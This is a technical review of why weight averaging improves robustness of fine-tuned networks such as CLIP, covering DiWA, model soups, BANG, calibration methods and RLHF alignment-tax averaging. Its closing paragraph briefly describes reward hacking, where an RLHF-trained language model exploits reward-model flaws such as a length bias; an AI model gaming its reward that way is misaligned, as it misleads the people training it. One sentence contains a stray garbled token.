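Ramé and colleagues trained networks on clip art, product images and photographs, and tested them on artworks. Their results support the general value of diversity. Weight averaging raised accuracy further above the individual networks' mean when the networks made errors on different images. Averaging networks from separate runs also did better than averaging the same number of snapshots from one run. But if the training settings differed too much, the averaged network could be worse than the individual ones.

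The paper's measure of diversity divides the number of images that only one of two models gets wrong by the number that both get wrong. An image that both get wrong therefore lowers the measured diversity, even when the models give different wrong answers. Errors where the wrong answers differ may be the ones that averaging can correct, so the measure would miss some of the diversity that matters for FalseFalseTrue.

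### Flat minima

Cha and colleagues (2021) proposed another explanation in a paper on SWAD, a method that averages the weights from many points in a single training run. As Ramé and colleagues describe it, weight averaging finds flatter regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights raise the loss only slightly, and models in these regions perform better on new data.

Ramé and colleagues raise three objections. The theory behind SWAD gives no upper limit on the error caused by distribution shift. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions directly, does worse under shift than weight averaging. Combining the two methods helps on data like the training data but not on shifted data.

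The success of output averaging is further evidence against flatness as the main cause. Output averaging leaves the weights of each network unchanged, so it cannot move them to a flatter region. If flatness produced most of the gain, output averaging should do much worse than weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods using 20 networks on DomainBed, a group of five image datasets with distribution shifts. The table shows mean accuracies in per cent for two ways of setting the final layer before fine-tuning.

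| Final layer at the start | Single network | Output average | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| Already trained | 65.6 | 67.2 | 67.6 |

Weight averaging and output averaging both raise accuracy by about two points. Flatness might explain some of the small differences between them, but not the gain they share. Lin and colleagues' explanation and the variance explanation apply to both kinds of averaging.

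### Diverse features and how to use them

Recent work on training networks to learn more diverse features both supports and challenges the diversification explanation. *Rich feature learning via diversification* introduces DOREEN, a method that trains several networks together with a penalty for learning similar features. It then joins their features and trains a new classifier on top. This classifier can be trained in the ordinary way or with a method for finding invariant features, such as V-REX, which favours classifiers that do equally well in every training environment.

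The choice of classifier mattered much more than the added diversity in a test on ColoredMNIST. In this version, colour predicted the label better than the digit did during training, but not in every test environment. The table shows accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Features from ordinary training | Features from DOREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| V-REX | 66.0 | 69.6 |

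Diverse features raised accuracy by about five points when ordinary training determined how they were used, but accuracy was still far below the 50% expected from guessing. With V-REX, accuracy was about 70% and diversity helped less. In a version where the digit was the more predictive feature in training, ordinary training on DOREEN's features reached 76.2% and V-REX reached 85.6%.

The results support the view that diverse features are useful. DOREEN uses diversity to give the classifier a larger set of invariant features, then tries to discard the spurious ones, whereas Lin and colleagues keep the spurious features and reduce the influence of each. The supplement to *Rich feature learning via diversification* makes this disagreement explicit, citing earlier work that found diversification insufficient on its own because many of the added features may be spurious and the model has no way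 to avoid relying on them.

ColoredMNIST is a hard case for Lin and colleagues' approach. It has two classes and one colour cue, so there are no other spurious features to dilute the colour's influence. The reported accuracy is also the lowest of three test environments, including one where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, whereas Lin and colleagues' theory is about average accuracy over many possible shifts. The experiment shows that diversity cannot replace selection when a single misleading cue dominates, but it does not test what happens when there are many misleading cues.

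DOREEN also improved results on more realistic images. On satellite photographs, for example, it raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 42.0% to 45.1%. The final classifier in this test learned from extra data in which the spurious correlation did not hold, so it could again select features. WiSE-FT succeeds without such a step, which suggests that selection is not always necessary.

### Soup-like gains from one fine-tuned model

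A model soup is the weight average of many fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) found that a single fine-tuned model can provide much of a soup's benefit. We would not expect this if soups work because their members have learned different features.

Their method, MonoSoup, starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each layer's weights. It splits this change into a few strong directions, $W_{\text{high}}$, and many weak ones, $W_{\text{low}}$. It then adds back to the pretrained weights

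$$\lambda\,W_{\text{low}}+(1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{high}},$$

where the method calculates $\lambda$ for each layer from how the change is spread over the directions. It needs no further data or training.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested MonoSoup on 70 fine-tuned versions of a CLIP model. The table shows the mean accuracy (%) of four of these versions on the five ImageNet variants.

| Fine-tuned model | Before | After MonoSoup |
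|---|---|---|
| Best on the variants | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| Worst on the variants | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| Best on ImageNet | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 38.6 | 45.2 |

A soup of all 70 models scored 51.4%. MonoSoup came close only when it started from the model that was best on the variants, and a developer would need shifted test data to identify that model. A version of MonoSoup with a manually chosen split between strong and weak directions reached 51.6% from the same starting point. MonoSoup improved the weaker models much more, but they still scored well below the soup.

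These results weaken the case that robustness requires many different fine-tuned models. They are not evidence against diversification in WiSE-FT, because MonoSoup also combines the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. If $\lambda$ is 1/2 in every layer, MonoSoup keeps half of the change from fine-tuning, which is the same as WiSE-FT with equal shares of the two models. Other values of $\lambda$ only change how much of each direction MonoSoup keeps. The gains could therefore come from combining CLIP's features with those of the fine-tuned model.

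In the same work, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 models and found that merging worked better when fine-tuning had changed the two models' weights in similar directions. This result is harder to fit with diversification. If averaging is useful because models differ, one might expect merging to work worse when those changes are similar.

Part of this pattern may come from the merging method, called Model Stock. It averages the two changes and multiplies the result by

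$$\frac{2\cos\beta}{1+\cos\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the changes in a given layer. With a cosine of 0.8, it keeps 89% of the average change, but with a cosine of 0.2, it keeps only 33%. Pairs with dissimilar changes therefore end up close to the pretrained model and lose much of what they learned in fine-tuning, whether or not their features would have complemented each other.

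In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built ordinary soups by adding only models whose changes were similar to those of the models already included. These soups did about as well as soups whose members were chosen by validation accuracy. This shows that similarity is a useful guide for choosing models to average, but not that differences between their features are harmful.

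The contrast with DiWA is also smaller than it seems. Ramé and colleagues measured differences in predictions, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured differences in weights. Two models can have similar enough weights to average well and still make different errors. The baselines also differ. Ramé and colleagues compared the average with the mean accuracy of its members, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better member. The 70 CLIP models are public, so researchers could measure how similar the changes in weights are for each pair and how often the two models give different wrong answers. They could then test which measure better predicts the share of joint errors that averaging corrects.

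## Balanced averaging: correcting an overconfident fine-tuned model

The toy model gives the two averaged models equal influence. In practice, a model that produces larger scores has more influence on the average, even on images that it gets wrong. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP is overconfident under distribution shift, meaning that it assigns its predictions higher probabilities than its accuracy warrants. Their method, balanced averaging (BANG), changes the fine-tuning to make the model less confident before averaging. This raises mean accuracy on the five ImageNet variants from 63.0% to 64.9%. Better balance probably explains part of the gain, but the new training also makes the fine-tuned model itself more accurate.

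### How one model comes to dominate

Lin and colleagues return to the toy example of two models that each use 2 invariant and 3 spurious features, with no features in common. They multiply the second model's feature mask and class weights by $\lambda>1$, which multiplies every class's score by $\lambda^2$. The model's predictions stay the same, but its confidence rises. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 58%. With $\lambda^2=5$, the scores become 10, 5 and 5, and the probability rises to 99%.

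In the weight average, each of the second model's features now has $\lambda^2$ votes, while each of the first model's features has one. Suppose the picture shows a dog and all three of the second model's spurious features indicate "cow". The second model then favours "cow" by $\lambda^2$ votes. The first model can favour "dog" by at most 5 votes, when all its features are right. Once $\lambda^2$ exceeds 5, the first model can no longer correct this error, and it affects the prediction only when the second model's scores are tied. In the proof of their Proposition 4, Lin and colleagues derive the accuracy in this case as

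$$1-\frac{2p^3}{27}-\frac{5p^6}{243}.$$

At a shift probability of $p=0.9$, this accuracy is 93.5%, compared with 97.3% for two balanced models. Counting votes also gives the accuracy for smaller imbalances.

| Votes per feature of the second model ($\lambda^2$) | Accuracy of the average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1, or anything below 2 | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 93.7% |
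| more than 5 | 93.5% |

A mild imbalance between the models doesn't reduce accuracy here, because it rarely changes the average's prediction. A severe imbalance more than doubles the error rate, but the average does much better than either model alone (86.5%), because the model with less influence still breaks ties.

### Equal influence is not always best

The two models in this example are equally good. If one is more reliable under shift, the theory gives a different recommendation. Let $s$ be the number of votes that each of the second model's features has, and let $m=(1-p)n_s+n_v$ and $m'=(1-p)n_s'+n_v'$ be the average leads that the two models give the true class. For models without shared features, the quantity that determines accuracy in the approximate formula becomes

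$$t(s)=\frac{m+s\,m'}{\sqrt{n_s+s^2n_s'}},\qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad s=\frac{m'/n_s'}{m/n_s}.$$

The best weight therefore depends on how much signal each model has per spurious feature. In the toy version of WiSE-FT, the pretrained model has 2 invariant and 4 spurious features, and the fine-tuned model has 1 and 6. The best value of $s$ is 0.44, so a fine-tuned feature should have less than half the influence of a pretrained one. Using this value raises $t$ from 1.26 to 1.37.

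Reducing the fine-tuned model's influence could thus help on shifted data even if its confidence exactly matched CLIP's. Any test of BANG has to separate this effect from the benefit of correcting an imbalance in confidence.

### How overconfident the fine-tuned model is

Lin and colleagues defined a model's confidence on an image as the largest probability it assigns to any class. They compared each model's mean confidence with its accuracy on each dataset. CLIP's confidence was close to its accuracy on every dataset. The fine-tuned model's confidence was too high, especially under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, its mean confidence was over 70%, but its accuracy was only 37%.

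Separate measurements by Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, confirm that the fine-tuned model's probabilities are much less reliable. They used the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

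where $N$ is the number of images. A value of 0.30 means that the two differ by 30 percentage points on average. The results are for the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.055 | 0.147 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.097 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| ObjectNet | 0.078 | 0.275 |

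On ImageNet itself, the fine-tuned model is only slightly worse calibrated than CLIP, so a developer who checked only ImageNet test images would miss most of its overconfidence.

### Why temperature scaling does not carry over to weights

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. Kumar and colleagues (2022) used this method to balance two models before averaging their outputs.

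A temperature chosen on ImageNet is too low for shifted data. After Lin and colleagues calibrated the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, its confidence on ImageNet-A was still over 60%, but its accuracy was below 40%. This would be a problem for output averaging too.

The other obstacle arises only when averaging weights. Temperature acts on the final scores, but WiSE-FT averages the parameters of every layer. Dividing the last layer's weights by $T$ builds the temperature into the network but leaves the other layers unchanged. Lin and colleagues argue that the features in those layers would still be biased towards the fine-tuned model.

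They tested this by averaging the two models equally in every layer except the last, where they varied the fine-tuned model's share from 20% to 50%. Even with the best share for each dataset, mean accuracy on the variants stayed at 63.0%, so adjusting only the last layer did not help.

Their toy model does not explain this failure. If the second model's features are too large by a factor of $\lambda$, dividing its class weights by the right constant gives each of its unshared features $\lambda\times 1/\lambda=1$ vote, which fully restores the balance. The failure probably comes from something the toy model leaves out, such as the many nonlinear layers of a real network. If averaging distorts the features in an early layer, rescaling at the end cannot undo the distortion.

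### BANG and its results

BANG fine-tunes in a way that produces a less confident model, so no correction is needed. It then averages this model with CLIP, as WiSE-FT does. Lin and colleagues tried two established training methods, separately and together.

- Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a lower value, such as 0.9, and divides the remainder evenly among the other classes. With ordinary labels, the network can always reduce its loss by making the true class's score larger. With a target of 0.9 and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the true class's score is about 9.1 above the others, so larger gaps no longer pay.
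- Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cow has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cow", so the network learns to give intermediate probabilities to ambiguous inputs.

The other settings follow Wortsman and colleagues, who trained for ten passes through ImageNet in batches of 512 images, using the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. Lin and colleagues tried four strengths of label smoothing, from 0.05 to 0.20, and used a software library's default settings for Mixup. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

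| Dataset | WiSE-FT | BANG, label smoothing | BANG, Mixup | BANG, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.7 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| ObjectNet | 57.3 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Mean of the five variants | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

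The paper gives the smoothing strength as 0.10, but the last column matches its run at 0.05. The choice hardly matters with Mixup, since all four strengths gave a mean of 64.8% or 64.9%.

BANG has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as WiSE-FT, but averaging lowers its accuracy instead of raising it. In WiSE-FT, averaging raised accuracy from 81.3% to 81.7%. The model fine-tuned with both methods drops from 83.0% to 81.6% after averaging. A developer who expects no distribution shift would therefore get higher accuracy by skipping the averaging.

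About 60% of the improvement under shift comes from ImageNet-A, and the mean gain on the other four variants is only about 1 point. The next table compares the percentage-point gains from using both methods for the fine-tuned model alone and for the averaged model.

| Variant | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the average |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.3 | 1.0 |
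| ImageNet-A | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ObjectNet | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Overconfidence does not predict this pattern well. The fine-tuned model was almost as badly calibrated on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet as on ImageNet-A, yet the averaged model improved much less on the first two. The gain on ImageNet-A coincides with a large improvement in the fine-tuned model itself. On ImageNet-R, the averaged model improved although the fine-tuned model hardly did, which fits the balance explanation better.

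### Confidence or accuracy

Lin and colleagues recognised that BANG might work simply because its fine-tuned model is better, and ran several controls. Some of the most useful evidence comes from results they report to show that the smoothing strength matters little. The table gives mean accuracy on the five variants for each kind of fine-tuning.

| Change to the fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model alone | After averaging with CLIP |
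|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Flipped images | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Rotated images | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Altered colours | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| Label smoothing, 0.10 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Label smoothing, 0.15 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| Label smoothing, 0.20 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 |

Flips, rotations and colour changes, which are common ways to vary training images, did not reduce overconfidence and brought little benefit after averaging. Lin and colleagues conclude that Mixup does not help merely because it varies the data. But these changes also did not make the fine-tuned model much more accurate, so they cannot show whether Mixup helps by reducing overconfidence or by improving the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

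Label smoothing separates the effects better, because at strengths of 0.05 and 0.20 it made the fine-tuned model slightly less accurate but still improved the averaged model by 0.6 and 0.4 points. The separation is clearest on ImageNet-A at a strength of 0.20. The fine-tuned model's accuracy barely changed, from 36.7% to 36.9%, while the averaged model's rose from 52.2% to 54.2%, or about 150 more images classified correctly. Flipping the images also left the fine-tuned model almost unchanged on ImageNet-A, at 36.8%, but improved the averaged model by only 0.7 points.

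These results suggest that lower confidence alone helps by perhaps half a point across the five variants. The estimate is rough because differences of a few tenths could arise by chance in a single training run. Mixup brings a larger gain, but it also raises the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3 points, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from lower confidence.

### Which errors BANG corrects

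Another control uses images that CLIP gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. If the fine-tuned model dominates WiSE-FT's average, a more balanced average should get more of these images right, and BANG's did. The images of this kind that WiSE-FT got right made up 10.6% of the data, compared with 13.4% for BANG.

Lin and colleagues trace the difference to the models' margins. A margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any wrong class, so it is positive when the model is right. On these images, the sum of the two models' mean margins was negative for WiSE-FT and positive for BANG. If the two margins for an image have a positive sum, averaging the models' probabilities always gives the right answer. If the sum is negative, the average may still be right, because the models may favour different wrong classes. This sum applies to averaged outputs, so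 it is only an indirect guide to averaged weights.

BANG's average recovers more of CLIP's right answers than WiSE-FT's does, but it improves less on its own fine-tuned model, by 8.3 points compared with 9.2. Its other changes must therefore add up to a larger loss, about 5 points compared with 1.4 for WiSE-FT. This means that BANG's average must lose more of the fine-tuned model's right answers, correct fewer joint errors, or both.

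We would expect this if CLIP simply had more influence. The evidence supports the claim that BANG reduces the fine-tuned model's dominance, but not the claim that equal influence explains the higher accuracy. The comparison with CLIP is more favourable to BANG, whose average gains 6.8 points over CLIP on the variants, compared with 4.9 for WiSE-FT.

### The rescaling test

To isolate the effect of scale, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model but reduced its weight throughout the network. This raised mean accuracy on the variants from 63.0% to 64.1%, more than half of BANG's gain. They took this as evidence that WiSE-FT benefits from better calibration.

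But their rescaled average is the same as WiSE-FT with a different mixing coefficient $\alpha$, for which they tried 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the fine-tuned model's influence, but it also moves the whole network closer to CLIP, which is more accurate than the fine-tuned model on most of the variants. The test cannot show whether the gain comes from a better balance or from relying more on the better model.

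Picking the best $\alpha$ separately for each shifted dataset, as Lin and colleagues did, adds a further advantage. Wortsman and colleagues had already reported 63.5% with a single value, 0.40, for all the datasets, so about half of the gain depends on knowing which shift the model will face. BANG reached 64.9% without that information, which makes its result more impressive.

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, handle this choice more carefully. They also search for the best distance from the pretrained model, but they search on 20% of the images in a shifted dataset and test on the other 80%. When they searched on ImageNet photographs instead, a smaller CLIP model averaged 47.5% on three of the variants, while Model Stock, a formula that needs no search, reached 48.9% with the same networks. ImageNet photographs are therefore a poor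 guide to the right distance from CLIP.

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, observed the same conflict when they combined CLIP with its fine-tuned version. The best share for the fine-tuned model was 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the variants.

A stronger test would vary $\alpha$ for both WiSE-FT and BANG. If BANG mainly corrects an imbalance, its best $\alpha$ should be higher than WiSE-FT's, because its fine-tuned model doesn't need to be down-weighted as much. BANG's advantage should also shrink when each method uses its own best $\alpha$, except for the part that comes from BANG's more accurate fine-tuned model.

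### Checkpoints of similar accuracy

To address the fine-tuned model's accuracy more directly, Lin and colleagues report in their last appendix that they fine-tuned CLIP many times without label smoothing or Mixup, using four learning rates, 4 to 20 passes through the training data and two schedules for lowering the learning rate. They averaged each fine-tuned model with CLIP and plotted the average's accuracy under distribution shift against the fine-tuned model's. The points followed a curve they describe as quadratic. BANG lay above it, so its average was more accurate than the curve would predict from its fine-tuned model's accuracy.

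This is the best evidence that BANG does more than improve the fine-tuned model. It is stronger if some of the plain checkpoints are as accurate as BANG's fine-tuned model. If none are, the comparison requires extending the quadratic fit beyond the data, where it can be misleading.

The comparison also does not show that confidence is the cause. Mixup may teach the network different features than ordinary fine-tuning does, and under Lin and colleagues' theory, this could make the average more accurate at any level of confidence. The plain checkpoints probably differ in confidence too, since a network that trains for longer has more time to become overconfident. Measuring each checkpoint's confidence would show whether confidence predicts the accuracy of the average after controlling for the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

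### Calibration during fine-tuning

Oh and colleagues make calibration an explicit goal of fine-tuning and do not average the fine-tuned model with CLIP afterwards. They prove an upper bound on both classification error and calibration error under distribution shift. Apart from terms fixed by the problem, the bound depends on the calibration error before the shift and on $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. A developer can measure both on data from before the shift. The ratio is small when no feature is nearly redundant given the others, so the bound is lower for networks that are well calibrated and have diverse features. The proof relies on the assumption that each feature has the same distribution before and after the shift, and that only the combinations of features change.

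Their method, CaRot, trains CLIP on images and captions, as in its pretraining, with a penalty that encourages diverse features. It also keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights during training. The first network learns to match this copy's probabilities as well as the true labels. This softens the targets, as label smoothing does, but by a different amount for each image.

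CaRot scored 62.6% on the five variants, compared with 57.5% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same study, and 83.1% on ImageNet, compared with 81.5%. Its mean calibration error on the variants was 0.079, close to zero-shot CLIP's 0.074 and well below ordinary fine-tuning's 0.219.

Across the five fine-tuning methods that Oh and colleagues compared, methods that were better calibrated under shift were always more accurate. This is partly automatic, because a model that becomes more accurate at the same confidence is less overconfident. But CaRot's calibration error was 0.14 lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, and its 5-point advantage in accuracy can explain at most 0.05 of that difference. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since the zero-shot model was better calibrated than all five fine-tuned models but more accurate than only one.

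Oh and colleagues also varied how strongly the network had to match the averaged copy. As they raised the strength from 0 to 1.5, accuracy on the variants rose from 59.5% to 62.6%, and calibration error fell from 0.180 to 0.079. Neither changed much more at a strength of 2. This result is consistent with better calibration improving accuracy, but like the tests of BANG, it doesn't isolate that effect. The copy is a weight average, so the network may learn from its more accurate predictions as well as its lower confidence.

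### A different balance for each image

BANG and WiSE-FT give the fine-tuned model the same share for every image. Variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), Zhu and colleagues' method, adjusts the share for each image in three steps.

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and CLIP gets wrong, and store the fine-tuned model's features for each of them.
2. For a new image, measure the distance $d(x)$ between its features and the stored ones.
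3. Average the two models' probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model a share of $\omega(x)=1/\big(1+e^{(d(x)-a)/b}\big)$, which falls as the distance grows. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from tests on ImageNet.

The images closest to the stored set mostly showed particular species, such as a kind of newt, for which fine-tuning had taught the network distinctions that CLIP lacked. The most distant were tattoos, cartoons and sketches, on which CLIP tends to do better.

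Zhu and colleagues justify VRF with a calculation like the one for unequal toy models. If the two models' errors are independent, the best share for the fine-tuned model is $V_0/(V_0+V_1)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of CLIP's and the fine-tuned model's errors on the image. Equal shares are best only when the two models are equally reliable. VRF reached 61.8% on the variants, compared with 60.2% for output averaging with a fixed share. It runs both networks, so it takes about twice as much computation as BANG.

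### Where BANG now stands

The table compares the accuracy (%) of these methods for ViT-B/16. The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the variants in the same study.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five variants | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT, α chosen on ImageNet (Zhu and colleagues) | 82.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| VRF, final layer trained first | 82.1 | 62.4 | 53.7 |
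| CaRot | 83.1 | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 53.8 |
| BANG, both methods | 81.6 | 64.9 | 53.8 |

BANG has the highest accuracy on the variants and the lowest on ImageNet. Part of its lead comes from how the studies chose the mixing coefficient. WiSE-FT scores 63.0% with equal shares but 60.6% when Zhu and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by ImageNet accuracy, a difference larger than BANG's gain. VRF's constants also come from ImageNet, so its score would probably be higher with settings that favoured the variants.

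The same trade-off appears in a comparison that leaves out ObjectNet. On the other four variants, BANG averages 66.5%, while Oh and colleagues report 64.0% for CaRot and 62.4% for Model Stock. But Model Stock reaches 84.1% on ImageNet, 2.5 points more than BANG.

More recent work rarely uses the same model and the same five datasets, so it does not settle the ranking. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested their method, MonoSoup, on all five variants, but with the smaller ViT-B/32, whose zero-shot version scores about 10 points lower. MonoSoup's best result there, 51.6%, is close to VRF's 52.0%. They also report that averaging MonoSoup's output with CLIP further improves the trade-off between ImageNet and the variants, so such methods may complement averaging rather than replace it.

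Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, used ViT-B/16 but tested on only four of the variants. Their method, GMixout, averages weights during training, so a developer doesn't need several fine-tuned models or a separate averaging step. It updates a small random subset of the weights at a time, keeps the rest at their values in a reference network, and regularly moves the reference towards the updated weights.

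A fair comparison would start both methods from the same fine-tuned model and plot each one's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on the variants for every value of $\alpha$. BANG would be a real advance over WiSE-FT if its curve were above WiSE-FT's throughout. The published scores show only that BANG does better when both methods use equal shares, and that it still leads by 0.8 points when WiSE-FT uses the best tested share for each variant.

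## The explanation applied to language models and reward models

Researchers have used feature diversity to explain why weight averaging helps language models keep their earlier abilities and makes reward models more reliable. Their experiments mostly test how well averaging works and do not measure which features the models use. The most direct evidence comes from text classifiers with planted shortcuts. Averaging the weights of two classifiers preserved a shortcut that both used, but shortcuts that only one used no longer determined the answers.

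### Averaging to reduce the alignment tax

Developers often train a language model on human preferences after its initial training, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training can weaken other abilities, such as translation, and researchers call that loss the alignment tax.

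In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of existing abilities during RLHF, by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, much as WiSE-FT does with CLIP. Three of them, including Yong Lin, had also worked on *Spurious Feature Diversification*. In each round of RLHF, their main model, OpenLLaMA-3B, generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while commonsense question answering improved at first and then declined.

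Averaging gave a better trade-off between gaining reward and keeping earlier abilities than nearly all the alternatives tested. These included stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting the changes to a few directions, and training the model to stay close to its earlier predictions. Another was mixing some of the original pretraining text into RLHF. With up to four times as much of this text as preference data, this method did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation.

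### A toy model with two tasks

To explain this, Lin and colleagues extended the toy model to two tasks, with one model trained for each. Each model uses $n$ features, and the two models share $n_o$ of them. None of the features is invariant, and each fails with probability $p$. If the two tasks have the same classes, each model's features can help with the other's task. If they have no classes in common, the second model's features carry no information about the first task, so averaging should not help.

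Their Proposition 5.1 gives the difference between the gains in these two cases as

$$F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt n\big).$$

According to this formula, averaging helps most when the tasks are similar but the models use different features for them. For example, two models may both recognise dogs, one by shape and the other by texture.

The formula has a problem, however. Its first term is the accuracy of output averaging, but the averaging method that the paper defines is weight averaging, which gives shared features extra influence. The proof also overlooks that a shared feature counts double even when the tasks have no classes in common, because both models' feature masks include it. With both corrections, the quantity that determines accuracy becomes

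$$t_{\text{same classes}}=\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-p)(n+n_o)}{\sqrt{n+7n_o}},\qquad t_{\text{no common classes}}=\frac{(1-p)(n+n_o)}{\sqrt{n+3n_o}}.$$

The table compares these values with the $t$ of a single model, so a figure above 1 means that averaging helps.

| Share of features that both models use | Same classes, printed formula | Same classes, corrected | No common classes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
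| 0% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging still works better for similar tasks than for unrelated ones, as Lin and colleagues conclude. But it improves on a single model only if the two models share fewer than half of their features. The models here may not meet that condition, since the RLHF model is trained from the model it is later averaged with.

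### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues argue that tasks have more in common in a language model's lower layers, which are near the input. A better representation of words, for instance, helps with both translation and writing good answers. They therefore expected averaging to help most in these layers.

They tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaging only one part at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging layers 1 to 8 improved both the reward and the abilities the model had before RLHF, while averaging the other parts gave different trade-offs. Averaging the lower layers had the same benefit with two other RLHF methods.

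This is the study's only experiment on the mechanism, and its evidence is indirect. The two models may use more of the same features in the lower layers, which would reduce the gain in the toy model, so the theory does not clearly predict that averaging these layers should work best. RLHF may also have changed the lower layers in ways that helped with neither task, in which case averaging would undo some of the damage. Freezing these layers during RLHF would be a useful control. If that worked as well as averaging them, the result could be explained without assuming that the average combines different features.

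The result led to a practical method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each of the network's three parts its own mixing ratio while keeping the mean of the ratios fixed. To choose the ratios, HMA collects high-reward answers from the RLHF-trained model and finds the ratios that make the averaged model most likely to produce them. On OpenLLaMA, HMA gave a better trade-off than a single ratio for the whole network. Using six or nine parts worked slightly less well than using three, probably because the ratios began to overfit the reward.

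Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two public models with about 7 billion parameters. In the table, the win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4, as judge, preferred to GPT-4's own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Commonsense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
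| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All the scores rise, though some gains are small enough to be due to chance. This comparison leaves out plain averaging, so it does not show how much the separate ratios contributed. It also does not provide evidence about features, since a method that undid harmful changes could produce the same scores.

### Averaging reward models

A language model trained with RLHF can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, for example by writing long answers if the reward model favours length. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this reward hacking by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaging their weights. DiWA, an earlier paper led by Ramé, explained weight averaging by the variance between training runs. *WARM* uses the toy model from *Spurious Feature Diversification* to explain why averaging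 weights can do better than averaging outputs.

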